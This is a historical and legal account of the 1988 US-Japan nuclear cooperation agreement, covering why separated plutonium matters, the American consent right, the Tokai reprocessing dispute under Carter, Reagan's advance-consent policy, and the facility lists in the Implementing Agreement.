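# American advance consent to Japanese reprocessing under the 1988 nuclear cooperation agreement

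## Reprocessing, plutonium and the American right of consent

The nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Japan, which took effect in July 1988, gave Japan thirty years' advance permission to extract plutonium from nuclear fuel over which the United States holds a right of consent. Until then, Japan had needed separate American approval each time it wanted to reprocess such fuel at home or send it abroad for reprocessing. Plutonium can fuel power reactors but, with further work, can also be used in a bomb. That is why the United States had required approval case by case, and why granting consent for thirty years caused a dispute in Congress.

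### From uranium to separated plutonium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that keeps the chain reaction going in most power reactors. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent, a fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel rods, and the rods then spend several years in a reactor. There, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, turns into plutonium-239. The spent fuel is still mostly uranium, but it also contains highly radioactive fission products and roughly one per cent plutonium.

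Plutonium in spent fuel is hard to use and hard to steal, because the radiation around it would injure anyone who handled the fuel without heavy shielding. Reprocessing removes that protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes worldwide, defines reprocessing as the separation of nuclear material from fission products in irradiated material. A plant chops up the spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium chemically. A fuel factory can then blend the plutonium with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for ordinary reactors or for fast reactors, which run on neutrons that have not been slowed down.

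American engineers developed reprocessing during the Second World War to get plutonium for the first atomic bombs. Civil reprocessing came later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008), planners expected uranium to run short and looked to breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume, to stretch the supply. A country that expected a shortage therefore had a respectable civil reason to want reprocessing plants.

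### Why power-reactor plutonium matters for weapons

Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is about 93 per cent plutonium-239. To get it, a reactor operator takes the fuel out early, before other isotopes build up. That is a wasteful way to make electricity, so power companies leave their fuel in for much longer, and the plutonium in it usually ends up less than 80 per cent plutonium-239. The American term for this mixture is reactor-grade plutonium.

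Reactor-grade plutonium can be used in bombs, though many people once thought it could not. In February 1977 Japan's ambassador in Washington cabled Tokyo that an American arms control official had told a Japanese diplomat this belief was wrong. The Japan Times reported the cable after Japan declassified it. In 1997 the US Department of Energy stated publicly, in *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a weapon.

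The Department of Energy acknowledged that reactor-grade plutonium is harder to make into a weapon than weapons-grade plutonium. Plutonium-238 gives off heat, which the designer has to carry away. Americium-241, which accumulates as the plutonium ages, emits gamma rays that endanger workers. The most serious problem is plutonium-240, which constantly releases neutrons that can start the chain reaction too soon, so that the bomb blows itself apart before most of the plutonium has fissioned. The National Academy of Sciences, in *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium*, rated the probability of such a premature start as very large. But the department calculated that even in the worst case a simple first-generation device would yield one or a few kilotons, and a one-kiloton bomb has a radius of destruction about a third of that at Hiroshima. Advanced weapon states could get yields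 broadly comparable to those from weapons-grade material.

History partly supports the sceptics. Every state that had built plutonium weapons by 1997 had chosen to make weapons-grade plutonium for them, sometimes at great cost. This is good evidence of what a government does when it has time to plan an arsenal, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it were in a hurry and already had tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium in store. It has hardly any bearing on theft.

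In planning its inspections, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture and so differs from a critical mass, the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction. According to *Findings on Plutonium*, reproduced by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, a large light-water reactor of 1,000 megawatts makes about 200 to 300 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 to 37 significant quantities.

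Time matters as much as weight. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal components for a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide, or unused MOX fuel | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These numbers are deliberately pessimistic. They are based on the assumption that the state has already built and tested every facility it needs and has the non-nuclear parts of the weapon ready, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, they show that reprocessing shortens the remaining work from months to weeks. Blending the plutonium into MOX fuel adds back little of that time, although the agency places mixtures towards the slower end of their range.

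A state with reprocessing plants and a stock of separated plutonium has what specialists call a latent capability, meaning that it could fairly quickly build nuclear weapons that it has forgone or is forbidden to have. It can have this capability without intending to make a bomb or breaking any rule. Congress nonetheless treated the capability itself as a danger in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which names the "direct capability to manufacture" nuclear explosives as a grave threat alongside the explosives themselves.

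### How the consent right follows the material

A consent right is a promise the partner country makes in return for supply. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*) lists the promises an American agreement must contain, and three of them concern consent. The partner may not transfer material to another country without American consent. It may not reprocess the material, or otherwise alter plutonium or irradiated fuel "in form or content", without prior American approval. It may store separated plutonium only in places the United States has approved in advance.

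The phrase "produced through the use of" extends these promises from the fuel that America ships to whatever that fuel becomes, and to whatever comes out of a reactor that America supplied.

Suppose an American company sends 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium fuel to a utility in a partner country. When the utility unloads the spent fuel some years later, it contains about 200 kg of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities. This plutonium formed in the reactor, and the United States never owned or exported it. The utility still needs American consent to send the spent fuel to a third country for reprocessing, and the reprocessing itself needs American approval. The utility also needs consent to bring the separated plutonium home, and American approval for the facility that stores it and for making it into MOX fuel.

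If the utility buys its next 20 tonnes of fuel from a different supplier, with no American material in it, but loads them into a reactor that an American firm exported under the agreement, the consent right still applies because of the reactor. The United States has no say only if both the fuel and the reactor come from elsewhere. Plutonium produced without American fuel or reactors would be chemically much the same as the rest, and only the accounts would distinguish it. The right therefore most constrains countries that built their nuclear industry with American reactors and American enriched uranium, and a country that can diversify its suppliers can slowly escape it.

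### The layers of law

The Non-Proliferation Treaty underlies the American rules. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. In these states, safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, including reprocessing. The IAEA says their purpose is to verify peaceful use and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, and it concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. The treaty does not ban civil reprocessing and inspectors cannot forbid it, so a supplier that wants a veto has to obtain it by contract.

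The American contract is the 123 agreement, named after the section that governs it. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, describes it as a framework that authorises significant trade in reactors and fuel but does not guarantee any, and under which individual exports still need licences. Besides the three consent promises, section 123 requires six others. For example, the partner must keep safeguards on the supplied material for as long as it holds it, even if the agreement ends, and the United States must have the right to demand the material back if the partner explodes a nuclear device.

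Congress reviews each agreement for 30 and then 60 days of continuous session. An agreement that meets all nine requirements can take effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Blocking an agreement this way is difficult because the President can veto a joint resolution. Before a 1985 amendment, Congress could in principle block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. If the President exempts an agreement from one of the nine requirements, it fails unless Congress enacts a resolution in its favour, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, must win the vote.

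A 123 agreement sets the terms on which a partner may request American consent. The United States usually answers a particular request through a subsequent arrangement, which is regulated by section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy must obtain the agreement of the Secretary of State and consult the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Secretary of Energy then publishes a notice, with a written finding that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", and waits at least fifteen days. For requests to reprocess, to send fuel to a third country for reprocessing, or to move more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium, the Secretary must also report the reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress and let fifteen days of continuous session pass. Section 131 also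 provides for timely consideration of requests, and faster handling where an agreement that Congress has reviewed already contains the terms.

The most demanding part of section 131 applies to reprocessing plants that had neither handled power-reactor fuel nor received American approval to do so before 10 March 1978, and to the return of plutonium to states without nuclear weapons. The Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, meaning whether the United States would find out that a state had taken the material for a bomb well before the bomb could exist. For reprocessing in older plants, the Secretary of Energy need only try to secure comparable conditions.

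The test compares the time needed to detect a diversion with the time needed to turn the diverted material into a weapon. Separated plutonium makes the test hard to pass on timing alone, because that conversion may take only a few weeks. But the statute sets no minimum number of days, and the word "foremost" implies that other factors count too. The statute does not say how far those factors can make up for a short warning.

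The timely-warning test and the nine requirements in their present form both date from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In October 1976 President Ford announced that the United States should no longer regard reprocessing as a necessary step in nuclear power, and in April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing at home. The Act extended this caution to foreign nuclear trade. It rewrote section 123, created section 131, and instructed the President to begin renegotiating existing agreements at once to match the requirements for new ones.

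The same Act committed the United States to being a reliable supplier to countries with sound non-proliferation policies, and the two aims conflicted. Utilities plan their fuel supply decades ahead, and a government that must ask permission for every shipment cannot guarantee them that supply. The United States also could not impose the new terms on its own. The Act let cooperation continue under the old agreements while talks went on. The agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community gave the United States no prior approval over reprocessing, and successive presidents extended cooperation under it by executive order from 1980 until the end of 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service.

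The preamble to the 1988 *Agreement for Cooperation* between Japan and the United States dates the previous agreement to February 1968. The 1988 text replaced that agreement, and an attached Implementing Agreement gave advance consent to most of the reprocessing Japan was expected to request. The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, described the change in its legal opinion *B-230201* (1988). American officials had previously applied the section 131 tests to each request. Japan could now reprocess American-controlled fuel and store the plutonium at designated sites at home, or send spent fuel to designated plants in Britain and France and take the plutonium back, for the life of the agreement. The consent also covered Japanese facilities that had not yet been built. The United States kept its legal right of consent and could suspend the permission in extreme cases.

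## From case-by-case approval to advance consent, 1977 to 1987

The advance consent that took effect in 1988 reversed an American policy that was only eleven years old. In 1977 President Carter tried to keep Japan from starting its first reprocessing plant as designed. In 1982 President Reagan offered consent for the life of the same plant. The plant had changed little in between, but American officials had failed to talk their allies out of reprocessing, and those who thought refusing consent would damage the alliance for little gain had won the argument in Washington.

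### The quarrel over Tokai

The pilot plant at Tokai-mura, a village north-east of Tokyo, could handle 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year and had cost more than $200 million. In the late 1960s American officials had urged Japan to build it, according to the State Department's *US-Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a briefing paper of November 1980. It was nearly ready when Carter took office in January 1977 with a promise to curb the spread of plutonium. On 1 February his Vice President, Walter Mondale, told Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda in Tokyo that reprocessing plants able to produce weapons-grade material were "simply bomb factories", according to the declassified record of the meeting cited in Costello's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2003).

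Carter had less legal authority over the plant than his aims required. The 1968 agreement let Japan reprocess American-supplied fuel once the two governments jointly determined that safeguards could work effectively. The United States could withhold its agreement, but the clause concerned only safeguards. Carter's officials privately admitted that demanding a redesign of the plant would go far beyond the clause's intended purpose.

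Fukuda publicly called the matter one of life and death for Japan, which imported nearly all its oil. His envoy Ryukichi Imai told American officials that Japan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for the treaty's promised help with peaceful nuclear power, and had built Tokai with American encouragement. He proposed limiting reprocessing to a few countries with advanced nuclear programs, including Japan. American officials found this openly discriminatory, and it conflicted with their wish to avoid setting any precedent.

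In early June the American negotiators asked whether Tokai could run on a modified process that never produced pure plutonium. Experts from both countries then spent two weeks in Japan comparing fourteen ways to operate the plant. *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (1977) reported the results. It was written by Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, and two senior State Department officials, Richard Holbrooke and Joseph Nye.

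Several of the methods were forms of coprocessing, which keeps uranium mixed with the plutonium so that the plant never yields plutonium alone. Others would also leave the product too radioactive to handle safely. For comparison, the experts looked at running the plant as built and blending the plutonium with uranium at the end. They estimated the changes could cost $240 million to $2.2 billion, including interest on facilities left idle. Smith and his colleagues ruled out the options that left the product highly radioactive and any that required major rebuilding or a long delay. The remaining options would cost from $15 million, for better safeguards instruments alone, to about $400 million.

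None of this would have added much security. Smith and his colleagues conceded that no alternative was foolproof against diversion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out in August that a country with a suitable facility could separate the plutonium from a coprocessed blend, possibly within days.

On 12 July, the day after the experts finished, Mike Mansfield warned in a cable that the damage to relations with Japan would be lasting and severe, and that delay would harden both sides' positions. Mansfield, a former Senate majority leader, had been ambassador in Tokyo for only a few weeks. According to The Japan Times, which reported on the papers after their release, he argued that the United States could hardly accept reprocessing in Britain, France and West Germany while showing distrust of Japan. Carter wrote on the cable that he would personally speed up a compromise.

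The options paper gave Carter three choices. Japan could run Tokai as built, with a limited amount of fuel, to test advanced safeguards. It could start the plant as built, with about 70 tonnes of fuel, if it agreed to a large coprocessing experiment afterwards. Or it could wait until the plant had been converted to coprocessing. The State Department favoured the second option, and Carter chose it in August. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance* lists what he wanted in return. Japan was to say publicly that it was too early to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors, put off any major move towards a second plant of 1,500 tonnes, allow continuous inspection, and support the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study Carter had proposed in the hope of finding fuel cycles without separated plutonium.

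In Tokyo at the end of August, the Japanese negotiators asked for two years before deciding on coprocessing. In exchange, they offered to delay building a plant that would turn Tokai's plutonium solution into solid oxide. Smith's cable *Significance of the Japanese Offer to Delay Construction* (1977) describes the value of this offer. Japan had already spent $5 million on the design, and without the conversion plant it could not make Tokai's plutonium into reactor fuel and would have to buy or borrow plutonium abroad. For the United States, plutonium in solution was one step further from a weapon than oxide, and the delay gave American diplomats an example to cite to other countries. Late in the talks, the Japanese side added that it expected help in securing plutonium for research, which Smith thought made the concession somewhat less attractive.

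The two governments announced the deal in September. Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, and Japan would store the plutonium instead of converting it. Japan got to run its plant unmodified, with 29 tonnes more fuel than the options paper had suggested, and the United States got a two-year pause in the next steps. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, a 1978 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that the fundamental problem remained unsolved. Both governments called the operation experimental, but at roughly one per cent plutonium, 99 tonnes of spent fuel contains nearly a tonne of plutonium, or more than a hundred significant quantities.

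### What each extension cost

The two years ended without a settlement, so the arrangement was extended, first to April 1980 and then to 30 April 1981. Neither extension raised the 99-tonne limit. Japan also had to hold off on the second plant, and in the 1980 extension it said it was unlikely to acquire land for the plant during the new term.

The United States lost credibility. In 1977 Japan had accepted its condition that American-origin fuel would not be available for Tokai after two years unless the plant converted to coprocessing. After two years the plant was still running as built, and the fuel remained available. When an American official raised the promised conversion, his Japanese counterpart stressed how difficult it would be. The two governments also interpreted the ban on "major moves" loosely. Japan changed its law so that private companies could build a reprocessing plant,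 and Smith agreed with the responsible minister that this was not a major move. By late 1980 Japanese companies had formed a consortium to build one.

By November 1980 Tokai had processed about 79 tonnes and was due to reach the limit early the next year, in the middle of a campaign. American officials feared the effect on Japanese opinion if the plant had to stop, and they had little time because Congress had to review any new approval first. They considered offering another 99 tonnes, but the State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981), sent a few days before Carter left office, allowed 50. Japan promised not to make any major moves towards a new plant before 1 June. Fifty tonnes was a cautious amount, enough for about one campaign, so the plant could stay open but both governments could expect to be negotiating again within months.

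In July 1981 Reagan eased American policy, declaring that the United States would not hinder reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. Mansfield, whom Reagan had kept on as ambassador, called the American restrictions a thorn in Japan's side and wanted them removed completely, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records. Senator John Glenn, who was influential in Congress on non-proliferation, opposed an exception for Japan.

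The agreement of 30 October 1981, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Joint Determination for Reprocessing of Special Nuclear Material of United States Origin* (1981), let Tokai run at its full capacity of 210 tonnes a year. The United States gave up the small quotas that had made Japan return to negotiations, and it acknowledged the importance Japan attached to a second plant. Japan's obligations were now mostly technical. It would keep improving safeguards and convert Tokai's plutonium into a mixed oxide with as much uranium as practicable, for use in research on fast and other advanced reactors. This kept some of the blending proposed in 1977, but only after the plant had separated the plutonium. The two governments gave themselves until the end of 1984 to find a permanent solution.

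### Smith's proposal and the forecast of a surplus

The Tokai deals concerned fuel that Japan reprocessed at home. Japan also sent spent fuel to Britain and France, and had to apply for American approval of each transfer under a procedure officials called MB-10. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff described the test as a clear showing of "vital need", but in practice a shortage of storage space, together with plans to build more, had been enough. Mansfield reported that the Japanese found it embarrassing to ask each time. He expected a far bigger confrontation if the United States stopped them from bringing home plutonium they owned in Europe.

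Smith, who had negotiated the 1977 deal, concluded that the policy behind it was failing. The international evaluation had ended by 1980 without ranking fuel cycles by their proliferation risk or finding a technical fix for reprocessing. Smith argued that Japan and the leading European countries would continue reprocessing whatever the United States preferred. They already regarded it as an unreliable supplier, and each new dispute weakened the influence it needed for other purposes, such as getting them to tighten controls on their own nuclear exports. He therefore suggested approving reprocessing by trusted allies for several years at a time, with interruption only for a material breach. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) includes his proposals and the replies to them.

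Critics said this would be discriminatory. Smith replied that American policy had always discriminated, for instance by opposing reprocessing in Argentina and Brazil while condoning it in Japan. If equal treatment were the rule, he wrote, the United States would have to stop all nuclear exports or treat Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany. Because Tokai was already running, he argued, Japan could already make weapons material and a second plant would set no precedent. Holbrooke supported him, fearing that the Japanese would see continued resistance as indifference to their basic security.

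Japan's contracts in Europe also required it to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of new reprocessing plants there, and it faced heavy penalties if it could not deliver American-controlled fuel. An interagency paper concluded from this that the more expensive and uncertain European reprocessing became, the harder it was politically to ask Japan to give up a plant of its own.

David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, objected that Smith's plan made clear what the United States would give up but not what it would require in return. Gus Speth, the chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, argued that existing safeguards did not work for plutonium and that the United States should refuse to approve commitments made after 1977. Robert Gallucci of the State Department disputed the premise that breeder reactors were inevitable. Each fuel loading would contain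 enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons, and he saw no good reason for the allies to adopt the technology yet.

Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff warned that three planned reprocessing plants in Japan and western Europe would produce a surplus of several hundred tons of plutonium by 2000, far more than all the world's breeder research could use. He argued that the surplus would be dangerous in itself and would also drive its owners, and countries watching their example, to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors for economic reasons. He also disagreed that the United States was powerless. It controlled more than half of the fuel that the new French and British plants could reprocess and practically all the fuel for the Japanese one, so strict use of its consent rights could make the plants a doubtful investment.

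Oplinger was wrong to call the material weapons-grade, since power-reactor fuel yields reactor-grade plutonium, but his wider forecast was better supported. A 1979 State Department study had found that Japan would have more plutonium than it needed by 1990, even without the second reprocessing plant and with its reactor programmes on schedule. In August 1980 the White House heard that Japan's own Atomic Energy Research Institute agreed. According to the memorandum *Japanese Reprocessing*, the institute's draft report concluded that Tokai could supply all of Japan's foreseeable research needs and that Japan should not build a large new plant. Japan did accumulate a surplus, and its plutonium stock later reached tens of tonnes even though the second plant had still not opened.

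The forecast was correct, but it did not settle what the United States should do. Smith doubted that the country could prevent the plutonium without consequences it was unwilling to accept. Oplinger thought the consequences would be minor, because he saw little evidence that the allied governments, as distinct from their nuclear bureaucracies, cared very much. On Japan, the evidence supports Smith, given how far Fukuda had staked his own position on Tokai. Oplinger had the stronger case about leverage over plants that were still being planned.

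Carter authorised exploratory talks and noted that he might not wish to go forward. In September 1980 Smith sent a Japanese official, Atsuhiko Yatabe, a sketch of what he called programmatic approvals (Smith 1980). Every few years the two governments would review Japan's plutonium needs for the next ten. They would list the reactors that could use American-controlled plutonium, and a listed reactor would stay listed unless Japan cancelled it. Japan would still apply for each transfer, but would only have to certify that the plutonium was for a listed reactor and that the shipment matched the agreed schedule. Any excess would go into international storage. New reprocessing capacity would have to match the needs of breeders and other advanced reactors, and plutonium recycling in ordinary reactors would wait ten to fifteen years.

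This plan would have made approvals predictable while keeping supply tied to demand. Yatabe had already warned Smith in July that Japan might be unable to produce a forecast of supply and demand that would satisfy the United States. He had also said that the second plant simply had to go ahead. Smith's talks ended when Carter lost the election in November.

### Reagan's offer of June 1982

The new administration kept Smith's idea of long-term approval and dropped its link to demand. Reagan set out the policy on 4 June 1982 in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 39* (1982), known as NSDD-39. He made different offers to different partners:

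| Partner | What the United States would offer | What it would keep or seek |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Advance consent for existing plants and programmes, and a statement of intention for future ones | A new or amended agreement with stronger conditions |
| EURATOM | Approvals equivalent to Japan's | A right of consent over reprocessing, which it did not yet have |
| Other countries, on request | Advance approval to send spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing | Approval over what happened to the plutonium |

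Advance consent for Japan could cover reprocessing at Tokai for the rest of the plant's life and shipments to existing plants in Britain and France. Japan could bring the separated plutonium home and use it in breeders, advanced reactors and ordinary reactors, the last of which Smith's plan had not included. Reagan was also willing to allow exports of American reprocessing technology to Japan and to EURATOM, the European Atomic Energy Community, if they met the legal requirements.

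Japan's second plant came under a statement of intention, a weaker promise than advance consent. Under advance consent, the United States would make the findings required by the Atomic Energy Act at the outset, and Japan would not have to ask again. A statement of intention only told Japan that the United States expected to approve once it had enough information to make those findings. The law required officials to judge whether a plant would increase the risk of proliferation and whether inspectors would give timely warning of a diversion. To do so, they needed to know how the plant would work, which was not possible in 1982 because the second plant had no final design. However, a statement of intention was much less useful than binding consent to a company about to invest in a plant.

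Unlike Japan, EURATOM could already reprocess without American approval. Reagan offered to approve its reprocessing in advance if it first gave the United States the right to refuse.

In return he expected better cooperation against proliferation, especially in "sensitive regions of the world", and tighter controls on civil plutonium. NSDD-39 included no way to measure either. Japan also had to maintain its strong commitment to non-proliferation and meet the conditions on safeguards and physical security. None of these terms required Japan to separate only as much plutonium as it could use. Aaron had asked in 1980 what the United States would get, and the terms offered it diplomatic benefits at best.

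William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, circulated the corrected directive with the memorandum *United States Policy on Foreign Reprocessing and Use of Plutonium* (1982). In a comment dated 10 June and filed with the memorandum, an intelligence official wrote that the policy amounted to assent, and possibly assistance, to reprocessing in Japan and the EURATOM countries. He recorded the State Department's view that technical changes to the fuel cycle offered only limited protection against diversion, so policy also had to address political and military motives. He expected strong opposition in Congress and noted the NRC's concern about timely warning. His own agency had recently reported that reliably detecting a plutonium diversion was extraordinarily difficult.

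### The Nordic agreements

The new agreements that the United States signed with Sweden, Norway and Finland between 1983 and 1985 followed the narrower offer to "other countries". Each partner received long-term approval to send spent fuel to western Europe for reprocessing, while the United States kept its say over the recovered plutonium. The agreements showed that an administration could write advance consent into a 123 agreement and get it through congressional review. They were weak precedents for Japan, however, because none of the three countries had a reprocessing industry, and Norway had no nuclear power stations. Approving shipments to two nuclear-weapon states also raised few of the questions involved in storing, processing and using plutonium in a state without nuclear weapons.

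Senator Alan Cranston and other opponents challenged the approvals in federal court. The district court in Washington dismissed their case, *Cranston v. Reagan*, in 1985 without deciding whether the Atomic Energy Act allowed consent of this kind. The question was still open when the much larger Japanese permission came before Congress.

### The negotiation with Japan

Japan did not have to negotiate, because its 1968 agreement with the United States was valid until 2003 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act could not compel Japan to accept stricter terms. The agreement also favored Japan in one respect, since it made American consent to reprocessing depend only on effective safeguards.

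The 1977 dispute over the Tokai plant had shown Japan how little protection that wording gave. In an interview for *Nuclear Security Deficiency* (Ota 2017), Tetsuya Endo, later Japan's chief negotiator, recalled the dispute as a national crisis. A change of president had been enough to hold up a finished plant, and another could do the same. Japan also relied on American enrichment services and reactor components, so it could not comfortably ignore American wishes for two decades. Its negotiators wanted consent that would survive American elections and cover the large second plant, which the industry later planned to build at Rokkasho in northern Japan. In return, they could accept broader American rights on paper.

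The American negotiators wanted a new agreement that would bring Japan, one of the largest customers for American nuclear technology, under the requirements of the 1978 Act, including a proper consent right over reprocessing. It would also end a recurring quarrel with a major ally. Reagan had hoped to finish the talks within a year, but they took more than five years and missed the December 1984 deadline.

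Some of the resistance came from inside the American government. William Martin, then Deputy Secretary of Energy, told Ota that the Defense Department feared other countries, including South Korea, would demand the same treatment. The NRC worried about "material unaccounted for", the gap between the amount of plutonium in a plant's records and the amount inspectors can measure. Some plutonium always stays in a reprocessing plant's pipes, and measurements are never exact. Rokkasho's planned output was up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of one per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and inspectors could not easily tell such an error from a theft.

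Martin said that Reagan overrode these doubts because he trusted Japan and favoured the agreement. Reagan had a close relationship with Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone, and the two governments were working together on defence and economic policy. Martin's explanation is plausible, but it rests on one official's memory decades later. The internal American record of the talks was still classified when the National Security Archive published the Carter-era papers in 2017.

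By March 1987 the negotiators had a text, and Leventhal, Hoenig and Kuperman (1987) expected Reagan to approve it soon. Their report, *Air Transport of Plutonium Obtained by the Japanese from Nuclear Fuel*, examined the dangers of flying the plutonium to Japan. It came from the Nuclear Control Institute, a group critical of plutonium use. Ota found that the negotiators had concentrated on safeguards and energy supply and had said very little about protecting the material from thieves or saboteurs.

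Reagan's 1982 offer on the second plant was a statement of intention, but the final agreement went further and provided a way to extend advance consent to facilities Japan had not yet built. The two governments signed it on 4 November 1987. It would replace an agreement that ran until 2003 and, if Congress did not block it, secure Japan's reprocessing programme until 2018.

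## What the agreement permits and how the permission can be suspended

The main agreement requires both governments to consent to reprocessing. A separate Implementing Agreement gives that consent in advance for listed facilities. Japan can add its own new plants to the lists by notifying the United States. The United States can suspend its consent only in exceptional circumstances.

### The consent right in the main agreement

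Articles 3, 4 and 5 of the main text, the *Agreement for Cooperation*, contain the promises that American law requires about consent to storage, transfers abroad and reprocessing. Article 5 permits reprocessing "if the parties agree" and sets the same condition for altering plutonium or spent fuel in other ways, such as making plutonium into fuel rods.

A utility needs no consent to irradiate plutonium in a reactor, but it needs consent for the place where fresh mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel is stored before loading, because the storage rule covers plutonium in unused fuel.

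Article 5 alone would let either government refuse consent for any reason. Article 11 removes much of that freedom by obliging the two governments to make separate arrangements that supply the consent required by Articles 3, 4 and 5 on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis", and to carry them out in good faith. The arrangements must also be consistent with preventing proliferation and with each country's national security interests. An American administration that disliked reprocessing would therefore also break the main agreement if it simply dropped the Implementing Agreement and went back to answering requests one at a time.

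Article 6 requires consent before anyone enriches uranium covered by the agreement to 20 per cent or more. Article 11 does not cover this requirement, so Japan received no promise of advance consent for such enrichment.

Minutes attached to the main agreement narrow the United States' right further. The governments confirmed that they would apply the controls so as to avoid "hampering, delay or undue interference" in each other's nuclear activities. They also promised not to use the agreement to interfere with each other's nuclear policy or to gain commercial advantage. In 1977, President Carter used a clause about safeguards to press Japan to adopt a different kind of plant and to pause before building the next one. A president who tried this under the 1988 agreement would have to explain why it was not interference with Japan's nuclear policy.

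Another minute sets how much plutonium the right covers when a utility mixes fuel from several suppliers. If a reactor built without American equipment produces 200 kg of plutonium, and 70 per cent of the nuclear material used to make it came under the agreement, the agreement covers 140 kg. If the reactor itself came under the agreement, the agreement covers all 200 kg. The governments exchange inventories every year to keep track.

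The agreement gives Japan and the United States the same right of consent over nuclear material that each supplies to the other. In practice only the United States gives consent, and the original lists of facilities contain no American plant.

### The lists of facilities

The General Accounting Office (GAO) reprinted the articles of the Implementing Agreement with its 1988 legal opinion. The lists themselves appear in JAEA's *日米原子力協力協定*, a chapter on the agreement in a handbook by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. As of November 1988 they read as follows:

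| List | Facilities | What a place on the list allows |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 1 | Tokai reprocessing plant, a small research facility, two plants at Tokai that process plutonium, and the reprocessing plants at Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France | Reprocessing, alteration and storage, and receiving spent fuel from across a border |
| Annex 2 | The Fugen and Joyo reactors, two ordinary power reactors with plans to use plutonium, and three research assemblies | Storing separated plutonium, and sending spent fuel to foreign plants in Annex 1 |
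| Annex 3 | 33 other power reactors and the nuclear-powered ship Mutsu | Sending spent fuel to foreign plants in Annex 1 |
| Annex 4 | Plants that Japan was planning or building, including Rokkasho, a larger plutonium fuel factory, the Monju breeder reactor and 16 ordinary reactors | Nothing yet, but Japan may move them to another list when it needs to |

The difference between Annexes 2 and 3 follows from the storage rule. The owner of an ordinary reactor in Annex 3 can send its spent fuel to France, but cannot keep fresh MOX fuel on site under the advance consent. Before the owner can start burning plutonium in the reactor, Japan must move it to Annex 2. The governments agreed that Mutsu would never move to Annex 2.

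Article 1 also restricts where Japan may keep plutonium recovered at a listed plant. The consent to reprocess, store or transfer applies only if the plutonium is, or will be, at a facility in Annex 1 or 2 or at a designated research site, unless both governments agree in writing to an exception.

Research sites have separate annual allowances. Each site may store up to five "effective kilograms" of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, alter up to one, and reprocess irradiated material containing up to 500 grams of plutonium. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is a kilogram, so each site's storage allowance is a little over half a significant quantity. Japan may also send small plutonium samples abroad for irradiation and bring them back for testing. The governments also agreed in advance to exports of fresh natural and low-enriched uranium to countries they had designated, provided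 nobody there made it into highly enriched uranium.

### Sending fuel to France and bringing plutonium back

Under the old rules, Tokyo Electric Power had to complete an MB-10 form before it could send, for example, 20 tonnes of spent fuel from Fukushima Daiichi to La Hague. The company had to give the tonnage for each power station, the date, the destination and the reason for the transfer. Endo, the Japanese negotiator, describes the process in his history of the agreement, 遠藤 (2014), *日米原子力協定（一九八八年）の成立経緯と今後の問題点*. Company vice-presidents sometimes had to appear as witnesses while Congress reviewed a request. Approval took at least two or three months and sometimes more than six, and until then the company did not know whether or when it could ship the fuel.

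The Implementing Agreement lists Fukushima Daiichi in Annex 3 and La Hague in Annex 1, so the plant's operator can ship fuel to La Hague without waiting for US approval. Japan informs the United States before the shipment or as soon as possible afterwards. It also informs the French government in writing before the fuel leaves.

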